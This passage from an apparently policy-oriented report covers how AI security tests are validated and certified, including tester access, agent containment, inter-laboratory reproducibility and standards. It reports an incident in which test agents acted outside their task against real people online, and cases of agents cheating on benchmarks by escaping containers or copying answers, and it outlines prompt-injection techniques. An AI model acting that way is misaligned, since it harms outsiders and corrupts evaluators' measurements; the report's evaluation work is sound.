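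In 2026, developers still usually gave outside testers query access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and a few days to work. Government testers can get more access. For tests of hacking skill in July, AISI could switch off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, it may soon be hard for governments and outside testers to verify developers' claims about loss of control over AI. Apollo is among the testers that would benefit, but that does not affect whether its argument is sound.

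The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside testers without specifying what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, and they believe these match the code's own terms:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "best practice" | Queries only | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
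| 2, "the state of the art" | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities of words | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| 3, "more innovative" | Everything, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the test |

At level 3, the developer can keep the weights and let testers run approved operations on them through a controlled interface. A platform that compares suppliers should publish the access level alongside each score, since a product may look worse only because its developer gave testers more access.

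### Protecting the platform from thieves

A platform that does its job well becomes a target for theft. A thief who copies its withheld attacks gets working methods against many products, and the test becomes useless once suppliers can get the attacks too. If the platform also holds unreleased models from several developers, one break-in could expose them all.

Hurel and colleagues, who worked with 39 experts and had Google's support, list seven risks of giving outsiders access:

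- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers;
- tampering with it;
- misuse of ways round its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen passwords or keys;
- access that continues after the test should have ended.

Each risk has a rating for each of six kinds of access. The ratings are expert judgements, and the list leaves out government testers and openly available models. Even so, it shows that access can be dangerous without the weights. A tester who can only send queries may still learn a new jailbreak, and someone could steal the tester's notes.

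Most of the remedies are ordinary security practices, such as giving each tester only the access the task requires, ending that access automatically and logging its use. NIST promises to protect AITE's data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. That protection may be enough for genome images, but a developer worried about foreign intelligence agencies will probably want more before it submits an unreleased model.

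### Containing the agents under test

The danger can also come from the systems being tested. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system used for a hacking test. The institute had run the test 122 times on seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted outside its task against real people or organisations on the internet. Staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it.

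AISI had given the agents internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack, so they had not broken out of their test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, but agents broke the rules in other runs too.

Nine of the ten runs involved the same model, Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times. That 21 percent rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. A containment failure can therefore also distort the measurement, since a later agent may succeed with help that an earlier one did not have.

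In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test capable agents. NSA is the US National Security Agency, and CISA is the government's agency for civilian cybersecurity. Several of the practices address weaknesses that AISI had reported:

| Weakness in the July test | Recommended practice |
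|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access | Allow only listed addresses where possible, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway |
| General monitoring noticed the activity only afterwards | Watch for unexpected activity, and build ways to stop agents quickly |
| The instructions did not rule out deceiving people | State the task's scope and limits clearly |
| Agents used what earlier ones had left behind | Use each test system only once, and restrict communication between agents |

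These measures work only in combination. For example, replacing the test system after each run would not have removed material that an agent left on a public website. The three agencies also advise operators to expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes, to test the controls before relying on them, and to check containment before restarting after an incident. Operators should also tell affected outsiders and the government what happened.

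AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. Tighter control makes tests somewhat less realistic, because an agent that can reach only a few approved addresses cannot do everything a real attacker could. A platform can restore some of that realism by including imitation websites and mail servers in the closed environment.

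The joint practices concern agents that overstep on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, which excludes cases where an agent follows a planted instruction. In a security test, the tester is trying to provoke those cases. If the email assistant obeys a hostile message during the test, the contract must go to an imitation mail server, even if the address in the message is real.

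## How would a security test itself be validated?

A platform can give every supplier the same test under the same rules, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. Someone who doubts a kitchen scale can put a known weight on it. AI security has no such weight, because nobody knows how often attackers would really succeed against any product. Testers have to collect indirect evidence that a test is valid (it measures what it claims to) and reliable (repeating it gives the same result). Five checks can supply that evidence:

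| Check | What a good test of email assistants would show |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The attacks include every kind that the threat model allows |
| Agreement | Other tests of the same property rank the assistants in much the same order |
| Repeatability | The same laboratory, and then a different one, gets nearly the same result again |
| Sensitivity | The test finds weaknesses that somebody knows are there |
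| Prediction | Assistants that score badly suffer more successful attacks in use |

Benchmark designers often skip such checks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences up to 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same set of questions about them.

| What the designers did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
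|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Chose at least some test items at random | 17% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |

The 53 percent is a high estimate, because it includes designers who only argued that their tasks came closer to what users want. Nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, so the shares for security tests may differ.

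### Does the test cover the threats?

To check coverage, a tester lists the kinds of attack in the threat model and counts the test cases for each. An attacker could send hostile text to the email assistant through a message, an attachment, a calendar invitation or a linked web page. The attacker could aim to leak a document, delete something or falsify a summary, and could send the text in one piece or in several. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. A test with 10,000 cases covers only one of them if every case is an attempt to leak a document through a single message.

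*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) checks existing prompt-injection benchmarks in this way, using nine dimensions on which attacks can differ. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different attacks, all from a public contest against an email assistant. WASP tests agents that operate web pages, and one of its attacks hides the instruction in the page's code, where the user does not see it. StepJack spreads an instruction over several pieces of content that have no effect until the agent processes them together. A supplier could therefore do well on LLMail-Inject, the largest of the three, without facing the attacks in the other two.

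The attack catalogue of Vassilev and colleagues could supply a common list of rows for such a grid. Weighting the cells is harder. A test that covers 20 of the 24 combinations may be worse than one that covers ten, if the four it misses are the ones attackers prefer. A filled cell shows only that the tester tried an attack there, and that attack may have been weak.

### Do different tests agree?

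If two tests measure the same property, they should rank products similarly. The usual measure is the rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. For n products without ties, where d is the difference between a product's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Brokman and colleagues measured jailbreak rates with four scanners on four models, which allows a small check of whether the scanners rank the models similarly. The rank correlation (ρ) is 0.8 between garak and CyberSecEval, but 0 between Giskard and PyRIT. Even the 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement, because with only four models, two unrelated tests would reach 0.8 or more one time in six.

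*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models across 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. It groups the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Within the safety groups, the rankings often correlated only weakly. Some of the benchmarks may be bad, or their designers may use one word for different things. All the tests were single questions and answers, with no attacks on agents, so the study is only indirect evidence about tests like AgentDojo.

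Desai and colleagues also looked for agreement between tests that should not agree. The accuracy score on BBQ, a well-known bias test, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A security test can fail in the same way. If weak agents score well because they are not capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions, the test partly measures lack of ability, and its ranking will resemble a reversed ranking by ability.

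Two tests can also agree closely because they share a method. For the seven open models whose AgentDojo and AgentDyn rates appeared earlier, ρ is 0.88, but the same company ran both tests with the same kind of standard attack, so a model that has learned to resist that attack does well on both. Agreement between a fixed list of attacks and a team of skilled human attackers would be much better evidence.

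### Does the same laboratory get the same result again?

How many times a test should be repeated depends on the question it is meant to answer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers from nine governments had two models attempt each hacking task ten times. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results on 45 tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. Yet the uncertainty in the average success rate stopped falling after about five attempts per task, because random variation on individual tasks largely cancels out in the average.

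Random variation between repetitions does not cancel out when a single leak matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a test with fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can seriously overestimate a defence. The attackers in that study adapted from round to round, so a short test ended before they had learned much. Five repetitions may be enough for an average over many tasks but far too few to test the company's requirement that no contract leaks.

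Testers can also repeat only the scoring. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, had three models from different developers judge the same 2,996 runs, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.95. The ranking therefore hardly depends on which of the three models is the judge, but human labels are still needed to check whether the judges are right.

### Does another laboratory get the same result?

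The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has run several joint exercises relevant to validating security tests. In the pilot of late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks, none of which tested security. On school mathematics, Singapore measured 89.9 percent and the United States 96.4 percent, although both had given the model the same worked examples. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to how the software extracted answers and to limits on answer length. After the correction, Singapore's figure was 96.2 percent.

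The American result had a stated uncertainty of half a point, but the first gap between the laboratories was 6.5 points. The stated uncertainty covered only chance variation within one laboratory's procedure. When the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the model on a reading test, they got 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 points. An attack test leaves far more to the tester's discretion than a reading test.

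*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second exercise, which concerned safety rules in different languages. The third included planted instructions in nine languages, taken partly from AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Singapore carried out the main runs and the other institutes labelled the results, so the exercise compared languages and judges more than laboratories. It uncovered faults that no confidence interval would reveal. Some agents copied a planted instruction as ordinary text because it was in a field such as a profile description and did not look like an instruction. The scoring rules also counted an agent as failing if it refused the user's harmless task, so the pass rate combined security with usefulness.

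In the third exercise's hacking strand, Seah and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting they varied. The only setting with a clear effect was the randomness of word choice. Increasing it made Model E perform worse but did not affect Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, reports instead that Model F got worse and Model E was unaffected.

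The most informative comparison is a more recent one, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes ran the same 12 office scenarios on the same three models. They used the same success criteria and the same judge, and each ran every scenario ten times per model. But each institute built its own test software, with its own tools, method of simulating the user and limit on the length of a run. The scenarios involved no attacker. The agents had to handle sensitive data properly during routine work, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing internal notes to the guests.

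| Scenarios and model | Correct and safe, Singapore's runs | Correct and safe, Korea's runs | Safe, Singapore's runs | Safe, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six, A | 17% | 15% | 52% | 57% |
| Singapore's six, B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| Singapore's six, C | 23% | 27% | 55% | 47% |
| Korea's six, A | 21% | 20% | 46% | 40% |
| Korea's six, B | 36% | 32% | 60% | 53% |
| Korea's six, C | 19% | 18% | 37% | 38% |

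Baek, Noh and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. The figures support this for one row, where Model B's 58 and 35 percent differ by more than chance would normally produce with 60 runs each. But the whole gap comes from mistakes in the task, since B was almost always safe in both laboratories. In the two columns on safety alone, no difference exceeds 8 points and chance could produce all of them, so the two institutes agreed rather well on data handling.

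Part of the remaining difference comes from how runs were counted. Singapore left out 17 runs that hit its length limit, while Korea had no such runs. Counting those runs as failures lowers Singapore's figure for model B from 36 percent to 33 percent, compared with Korea's 32 percent.

The study also recorded how often a safety criterion could not be assessed because the agent had not reached the point where it applied. For model A on Singapore's scenarios, this happened for 2 percent of the criteria in one laboratory and 13 percent in the other. An attack test needs the same count, because a run in which the assistant crashes before opening the hostile message provides no evidence about security.

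### Planting known flaws

None of this shows whether a test finds the weaknesses that exist. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a simple filter got perfect security scores on all the public benchmarks used, but the researchers then got past it with a stronger attack, which exposed a weakness the benchmarks had missed.

A more systematic check uses reference systems, which are products with flaws that only the organisers know about. TrojAI did this for backdoor detectors. For email assistants, a study could work like this:

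1. The organisers build ten versions of one assistant that do ordinary work equally well. Six contain one planted flaw each, and four serve as controls.
2. They attack the controls themselves for several weeks, to make sure that these have no obvious flaws of their own.
3. They send all ten, under code names, to four laboratories with the same threat model, budget and deadline. The laboratories do not know how many versions have flaws.
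4. Each laboratory reports which versions violate the requirement and hands over the attack that proves it.
5. The organisers replay every reported attack and open the code.

The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that a laboratory finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of controls that it reports as flawed although the attack does not work on replay. Suppose the results are these:

| Planted flaw | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Lab 4 |
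|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter ignores attachments | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| The sending tool accepts any address | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| The assistant trusts forged sender names | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| The assistant obeys hidden text on linked pages | Found | Found | – | Found |
| Safeguards weaken in long conversations | Found | – | – | Found |
| False notes survive in memory | – | – | – | Found |
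| **Detection rate** | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 |
| **False alarms** | 0/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 | 3/4 |

Laboratory 4 detected every flaw, but it reported nine of the ten versions as flawed, so a report of a flaw from it is weak evidence that one exists. Laboratory 1 is the better tester for most purposes. Comparing the results for each flaw is as useful as comparing the laboratories, because three of the four laboratories missed the flaw in the memory, which points to a gap in their method.

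Six flaws are too few to grade a laboratory. If it finds 5 of 6, the 95 percent interval for its true detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. Estimating a rate of about 80 percent to within 10 points would take about 60 flaws. The organisers should also vary how easy the flaws are to exploit. If one version leaks on 1 percent of attempts, another on 5 percent and another on 20 percent, the results show the lowest leak rate that a laboratory reliably detects with its budget.

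The main objection is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, just as TrojAI's detectors found reliable backdoors more easily than unreliable ones. Organisers can reduce the problem by including old versions of real products with flaws that the supplier has since repaired. The laboratories might recognise these products, so the organisers would have to disguise them.

### When the laboratory matters more than the product

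The same study can measure the spread between laboratories. Suppose all four also test two ordinary products, X and Y, with 1,000 independent attempts on each, and report these attack success rates:

| | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Lab 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 2% | 6% | 11% | 5% | 6% |
| Product Y | 4% | 9% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Difference | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The products differ by 2 points on average, but the laboratories' results differ by 9 points on X and 8 on Y. If Laboratory 3 tests X and Laboratory 1 tests Y, they report 11 and 4 percent, and the weaker product looks almost three times as secure. When different laboratories test X and Y, 5 of the 12 possible pairings reverse the products' order.

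More attempts would not help. The variance of a single laboratory's result is the sum of two parts:

variance of a result = variance between laboratories + variance within a laboratory

The four results for X have a variance of 14. With 1,000 attempts, chance within one laboratory accounts for about 0.6 of that, and the choice of laboratory accounts for the remaining 13.4. Increasing the number of attempts to a million would remove only the 0.6.

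When each laboratory tests both products, all four find X more secure, and the difference of 2 points has a 95 percent interval of 0.7 to 3.3. The laboratories' habits affect X and Y alike, so their effects cancel out in the comparison. A buyer can therefore trust a ranking from one good laboratory more than two certificates from different laboratories. A rule such as "at most 5 percent" is less reliable, since X would pass it in two laboratories and fail in the other two.

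### Holes in the test itself

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a benchmark can go wrong even if it was sound when built. The article came out of an April 2026 workshop and reports no new experiments. It mostly concerns hacking ability, because it is about agents that do security work such as finding flaws in software. Its example is an invented benchmark called BrokenBench, in which an agent looks for known flaws in programs inside closed containers.

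| Class of weakness | What happens in BrokenBench | Proposed countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark vulnerabilities | The agent breaks out of the container and copies the answers | Strong isolation; secret markers that no honest solver would see; agents hired to cheat before the test opens |
| Temporal staleness | By 2026, write-ups of the flaws from 2024 are in the training data | New tasks at regular intervals, next to a stable set |
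| Runtime uncertainty | The agent writes a faulty program, the program crashes, and the agent gets credit for finding a flaw | Repeated runs with the worst case reported; outside monitoring of what the agent does |

Cheating also happens in real tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could exploit every task in some well-known benchmarks, though the auditors had encouraged them to. Cheating is less common without such encouragement. On 40 hacking tasks, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 had taken the answer from the internet, one in which o3 had, and none among nine other models. AISI reported cheating in its own tests of leading models in July 2026. NIST advises evaluators to check the logs for cheating, close loopholes and state in the task what is allowed.

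The automated attacker has a reason to break into the test software, though the email assistant it attacks has no obvious reason to do so. If the attacker is instructed to get the contract out and can reach the simulated mail server directly, it may put the marker into the outgoing mail itself. The judge will then record a leak that the assistant had no part in. To detect this, a tester can place a second secret marker where only someone tampering with the test would find it, and discard any run in which it turns up.

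Security tests go stale in almost the same way as other benchmarks, because suppliers train on published attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They also propose treating a test environment as secure if a cheating agent with a budget of $10,000 fails to break it. This proposal is weaker, as they partly concede, because any such limit on effort soon becomes outdated.

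### Do scores predict real attacks?

One limited way to validate a security test is to check whether an easy test predicts the result of a hard one. The figures from Nasr and colleagues are mixed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's fixed attack and their adaptive attack ranked the undefended model and the seven defences in a similar order (ρ = 0.83). The fixed attack would have picked out roughly the right defences, but not shown how badly all of them would fail against the adaptive attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, so its results could not be used to predict those of the adaptive attack.

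Real attacks are the better yardstick, and there are three places to look for them. Each has its own bias:

| Source | Why the data are scarce | How they are skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws | Suppliers can keep the reports private | Popular products and generous suppliers attract more reports |
| Disclosed vulnerabilities | Someone has to find the flaw and decide to publish it | One entry may stand for a flaw that works every time or one that works once in a thousand tries |
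| Incidents | A leak may leave no trace, and victims have reasons to keep quiet | Companies that monitor well report more than companies that do not look |

Raw counts of reported flaws can mislead. If assistant A has 40 reported flaws and 10 million users, and assistant B has 10 reported flaws and one million users, A has four times as many reports but fewer per user. The per-user comparison is also doubtful if A's supplier pays ten times as much for a report as B's.

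Incidents are also rare. Suppose contracts leak from 1 percent of the companies using A each year and from 2 percent of those using B. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 2,300 companies using each product, and every company that suffered a theft would have to notice and report it. In its November 2026 summary of a workshop on AI incidents, NIST still lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

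Scores also affect how much harm follows. Suppliers repair the flaws that a test reveals, and cautious buyers keep badly rated assistants away from valuable documents. Both reactions weaken the link between a bad score and later harm, even if the test was excellent. Thieves weaken it too, because they target the most valuable contracts.

A planned bounty would avoid several of these problems. The organisers would publish the test scores first, then keep the assistants unchanged and offer the same reward for the same period on each. If the assistants with the worst scores were also broken first and by the most people, that would be evidence that the scores predict successful attacks. The bounty would still miss attackers who prefer to sell what they find rather than report it.

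### What NIST's guidance covers

NIST has been writing guidance on several of these checks. Its AI 800-2 covers running automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026. The draft concentrates on what models can do, though NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective, since a model can be accurate on average and still behave erratically.

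*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cites that draft. The network asks evaluators to write down what a benchmark claims to measure, inspect the test items by hand, check that the difficulty suits the purpose and compare automatic scoring with human judgement. All of this would improve a security test. But the document does not cover adversarial testing, agents or the interpretation of results, which make up most of a test of the email assistant.

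One of the network's principles needs adjusting before anyone applies it to attacks. The network wants all models scored identically, but the instructions given to each model may differ if the aim is to bring out its best performance. A security test should instead bring out the attacker's best performance. Two laboratories should use the same success criterion and comparable effort, but not necessarily the same messages, because an adaptive attack will differ from one product to another.

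The planned testing standard, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), is still an outline. It would define terms such as validity, reliability and measurement error but leave the choice of methods to others. It also states that test results are valid only for a limited time and that some requirements are too vague to test. NIST intends to pass the finished draft to the American committee that feeds into the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The newest document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared on 24 November and addresses a different question, how much AI improves what people can do.

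AI 800-3 deals with the statistics. NIST argues there that evaluators should state an explicit statistical model of how scores arise, and tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The recommended kind of model separates the ability of the system from the difficulty of each test item. NIST reports that it measures uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and shows where the variation comes from. For attacks by several laboratories, one could add a third term:

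log(p / (1 − p)) = system + goal + laboratory

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the odds of success are p / (1 − p). Suppose one laboratory's attackers are good enough to double the odds. A product that leaks on 3 percent of attempts elsewhere will leak on 5.8 percent there, and one that leaks on 20 percent will leak on 33 percent. The laboratory has the same effect on the odds for both products, but the leak rate rises by about 3 percentage points for one and 13 for the other. To estimate that effect, laboratories have to test some of the same systems on the same goals and publish the results for each goal.

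## What can an official assessment conclude from these tests?

A certifier has to turn test results that vary with the attacker, the judge and the laboratory into a yes or no. What that verdict means depends on the requirement behind it:

| Requirement | Example for the email assistant | What the assessor checks | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The supplier has outsiders attack the product before every release | Contracts and test reports | Whether the attacks were any good |
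| Safeguard | Mail to outside addresses needs the user's approval | Whether the rule is on and covers every route | Whether users approve without reading |
| Resistance | An outsider with a week and a few hundred messages cannot get a contract out | Results of attacks | What a stronger or later attacker could do |

The verdict depends on the results of the attacks only when the requirement is for resistance. A supplier can meet a process requirement with a bad test result, as long as it ran the test and dealt with the findings.

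### The European duty and its standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in products such as machinery. The supplier's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, misleading inputs, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. The article doesn't specify what kind of attacker a system must resist or how often attacks may succeed.

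The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duty. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. It would probably not cover the email assistant unless the company also used the assistant to rank applicants.

Suppliers usually meet such duties by following a harmonised standard. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it comply with the law. The candidate for Article 15 is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, but following the standard gives suppliers no presumption of compliance until the EU cites it.

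The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. About twelve pages cover measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. About three pages on testing cover the events that trigger a test, the attacker's assumed knowledge, poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red teaming. The acceptance criteria fill less than a page, which leaves little room for separate limits for each type of attack.

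Two of the draft's principles also give assessors room for judgement. A supplier that cannot reasonably apply a technique may use another measure if it justifies this in its technical documentation, and compliance does not guarantee resistance to all attacks. Both principles are sensible while methods are immature, but in practice an assessor will often evaluate a written argument instead of a measured result.

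Another European standard is already finished. ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, announced EN 304 223 on 14 January 2026, and the website of its committee on securing AI, *TC SAI*, describes the standard as baseline requirements for AI models and systems. According to *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026), developers must test a system's security before release, and operators must test it again before deploying it. Both must publish a policy that explains how outsiders can report flaws. The standard combines mandatory "shall" provisions with recommended "should" ones. The standard itself is voluntary, and Woolslayer expected national standards bodies to adopt it by late 2026.

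An assessor can check conformance with most of these provisions by looking for a policy, a log or a test report. None of the provisions sets a maximum attack success rate. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells security testing and disclosure programmes, so it is unsurprising that he emphasises those parts of the standard.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) provides test methods but, as a technical report, sets no requirements. One of its criteria for when to stop testing is neuron coverage, roughly the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate. A 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, listed in the report's references, found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness, so even 90 percent coverage would be limited evidence that a system is robust. The report also covers only the machine-learning component and not its integration with other software, which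 an attack on the email assistant depends on.

### How product certifiers grade an attack

Certifiers of ordinary IT products have long used resistance requirements. Under Common Criteria (2022), the evaluation method of an international certification scheme, evaluators look for weaknesses and then try to exploit them, acting as an attacker of a set strength. At the lowest levels they search for known weaknesses only in public sources, and at higher levels they also analyse the product's design. The attacker's strength is Basic at levels 1 and 2, Enhanced-Basic at level 3, Moderate at level 4 and High at level 5.

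A certificate therefore covers only attackers up to a stated strength. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, explains that a level 2 evaluation assures resistance to Basic attackers and does not consider attacks that need Moderate strength or more. A product can pass with a known weakness if exploiting it takes more than a Basic attacker.

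Evaluators measure an attack's strength by adding up points for five factors. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, gives the range for four of them:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1, under a week | 19, over six months |
| Expertise | 0, a layman | 8, several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0, public information | 11, critical secrets |
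| Access (window of opportunity) | 0, unlimited | 10, difficult |

The fifth factor, equipment, adds points for special tools. On the usual scale, an attack that totals 25 points or more is beyond even a High attacker, and a Basic attacker can carry out any attack that totals less than 10.

Suppose a hostile email gets a contract out of the email assistant. The attackers used only public information, practised on their own subscription and needed only an ordinary computer, so the score depends on time and expertise:

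| How the attacker gets a working message | Time | Expertise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several specialists invent it by hand in seven months | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| The same specialists find it in three days with attack-writing software | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| A beginner copies it from a website | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, better software alone turns an attack that would not count even in the strictest evaluation into one that should make the product fail at the lowest level.

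Elapsed time carries the most points and is the hardest factor to rate for AI. It depends on tools that improve within months, and on luck, because a model's output is partly random. Expertise is also hard to rate, because software and published attacks can replace it. An assessor can rate the other factors more reliably from what the supplier publishes and sells.

The time scale is also too coarse. It gives the same points to every attack that takes less than a week, so it would not distinguish the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute jailbreak from its 7-hour one.

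Smartcard certifiers avoid part of the problem by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Under GlobalPlatform's smartcard figures, the seven-month attack would get 13 points for finding and 3 for repeating, counting only time and expertise. Once somebody publishes the attack, the score for finding it drops to 1, but the score for repeating it stays at 3. A similar table for AI would show how much of a product's score could be lost as soon as an attack is published. GlobalPlatform also notes that connected devices often receive regular patches, while smartcards often cannot be updated.

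Under Common Criteria, a second evaluator who repeats a test should also reach the same overall result. With language models, the results often differ. If an assistant leaks in 1 percent of attempts and two evaluators each make 200 independent attempts, there is a 23 percent chance that only one of them will find a leak. Evaluators must also calibrate any test equipment, such as meters. For AI tests, that rule would require them to measure the judge's error rates.

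### Adapting the points to deep learning

A project called ISO/IEC 25959 aims to adapt the points table to AI. The proposal, BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology* on the British standards body's website, describes a problem for evaluators, who have to search published research for attacks that might work on a product. From 2022 to 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Another 613 titles mentioned poisoning attacks. Evaluators can't read all of these papers in the few months that a simple evaluation should take.

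The proposed table would let evaluators discard attacks that need a stronger attacker than the certificate covers. It would express the five factors in terms that deep-learning papers already use, such as black-box or white-box access, computing time, the number of queries and how noticeable the change to an image is. The proposal gives three examples:

| Risk to users | Product | Attacks to concentrate on |
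|---|---|---|
| Low | Image recognition for personal use | Black-box attacks that need little or no knowledge of the product |
| Significant | A checkout that recognises groceries | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look cheap |
| High | A self-driving car | White-box attacks by someone who knows the training data, the model and its defences |

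The table would also link Common Criteria's four strengths to the three assurance levels in EU cybersecurity law (Basic, Substantial and High). Researchers could then score their own attacks, so each laboratory wouldn't have to repeat the scoring.

The filter can miss attacks that a beginner could reuse. At low risk, the proposal would exclude attacks that require training a model to design a sticker, because the assumed attacker knows little about deep learning. But someone else can train the model and publish the finished design, which a beginner only has to print. Evaluators would need to score the effort of reusing an attack as well as the effort of inventing it, as they do for smartcards.

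No certifier can use the table yet. ISO lists the project as under development, at the stage of circulating comments, and limits its main scope to image recognition. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a summary of a 1 October talk at the Common Criteria conference, reports that eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States were still writing attack scenarios. The editors now also want to cover language models and agents. Trying the scores on a model product is only a possible future project, so nobody has shown that two laboratories would score the same attack similarly.

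### China's standards system

TC 260, the committee that called for security indicators in its 2019 white paper, has since built a much larger programme. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), from a project that follows Chinese standards for European bodies, counts 43 ongoing and planned projects. They cover general terms, foundations such as data security, key technologies, management, and products and applications. By early 2025, according to SESEC (2025), TC 260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three implementation guidelines, and was working on one mandatory standard. The programme also covers "cognitive" and "ethical" security, so much of it does not concern attackers.

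Some of these standards support binding rules. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment from providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. TC 260's system links that duty to a standard for assessing machine-learning algorithms. SESEC judged in 2024 that the rules still lacked technical standards and that standards written to support them would very likely become mandatory.

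Numerical limits appear in a voluntary standard from outside TC 260, T/CSAS 0030-2025. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025) took effect on 29 December 2025. It contains all three kinds of requirement. Developers must keep a versioned library of attacks (a process), restrict access to the model's parameters (a safeguard) and measure how the system responds to attacks (resistance). Its indicators are the attack success rate, the refusal rate, the degree of model theft and the average number of queries per successful attack. For generative systems it suggests these limits:

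| Level | Refusal rate | Degree of model theft | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Below 30% | Above 30% | Below 5 |
| Standard | At least 30% | At most 30% | At least 5 |
| Enhanced | At least 90% | At most 10% | At least 10 |
| Strict | At least 95% | At most 5% | At least 30 |

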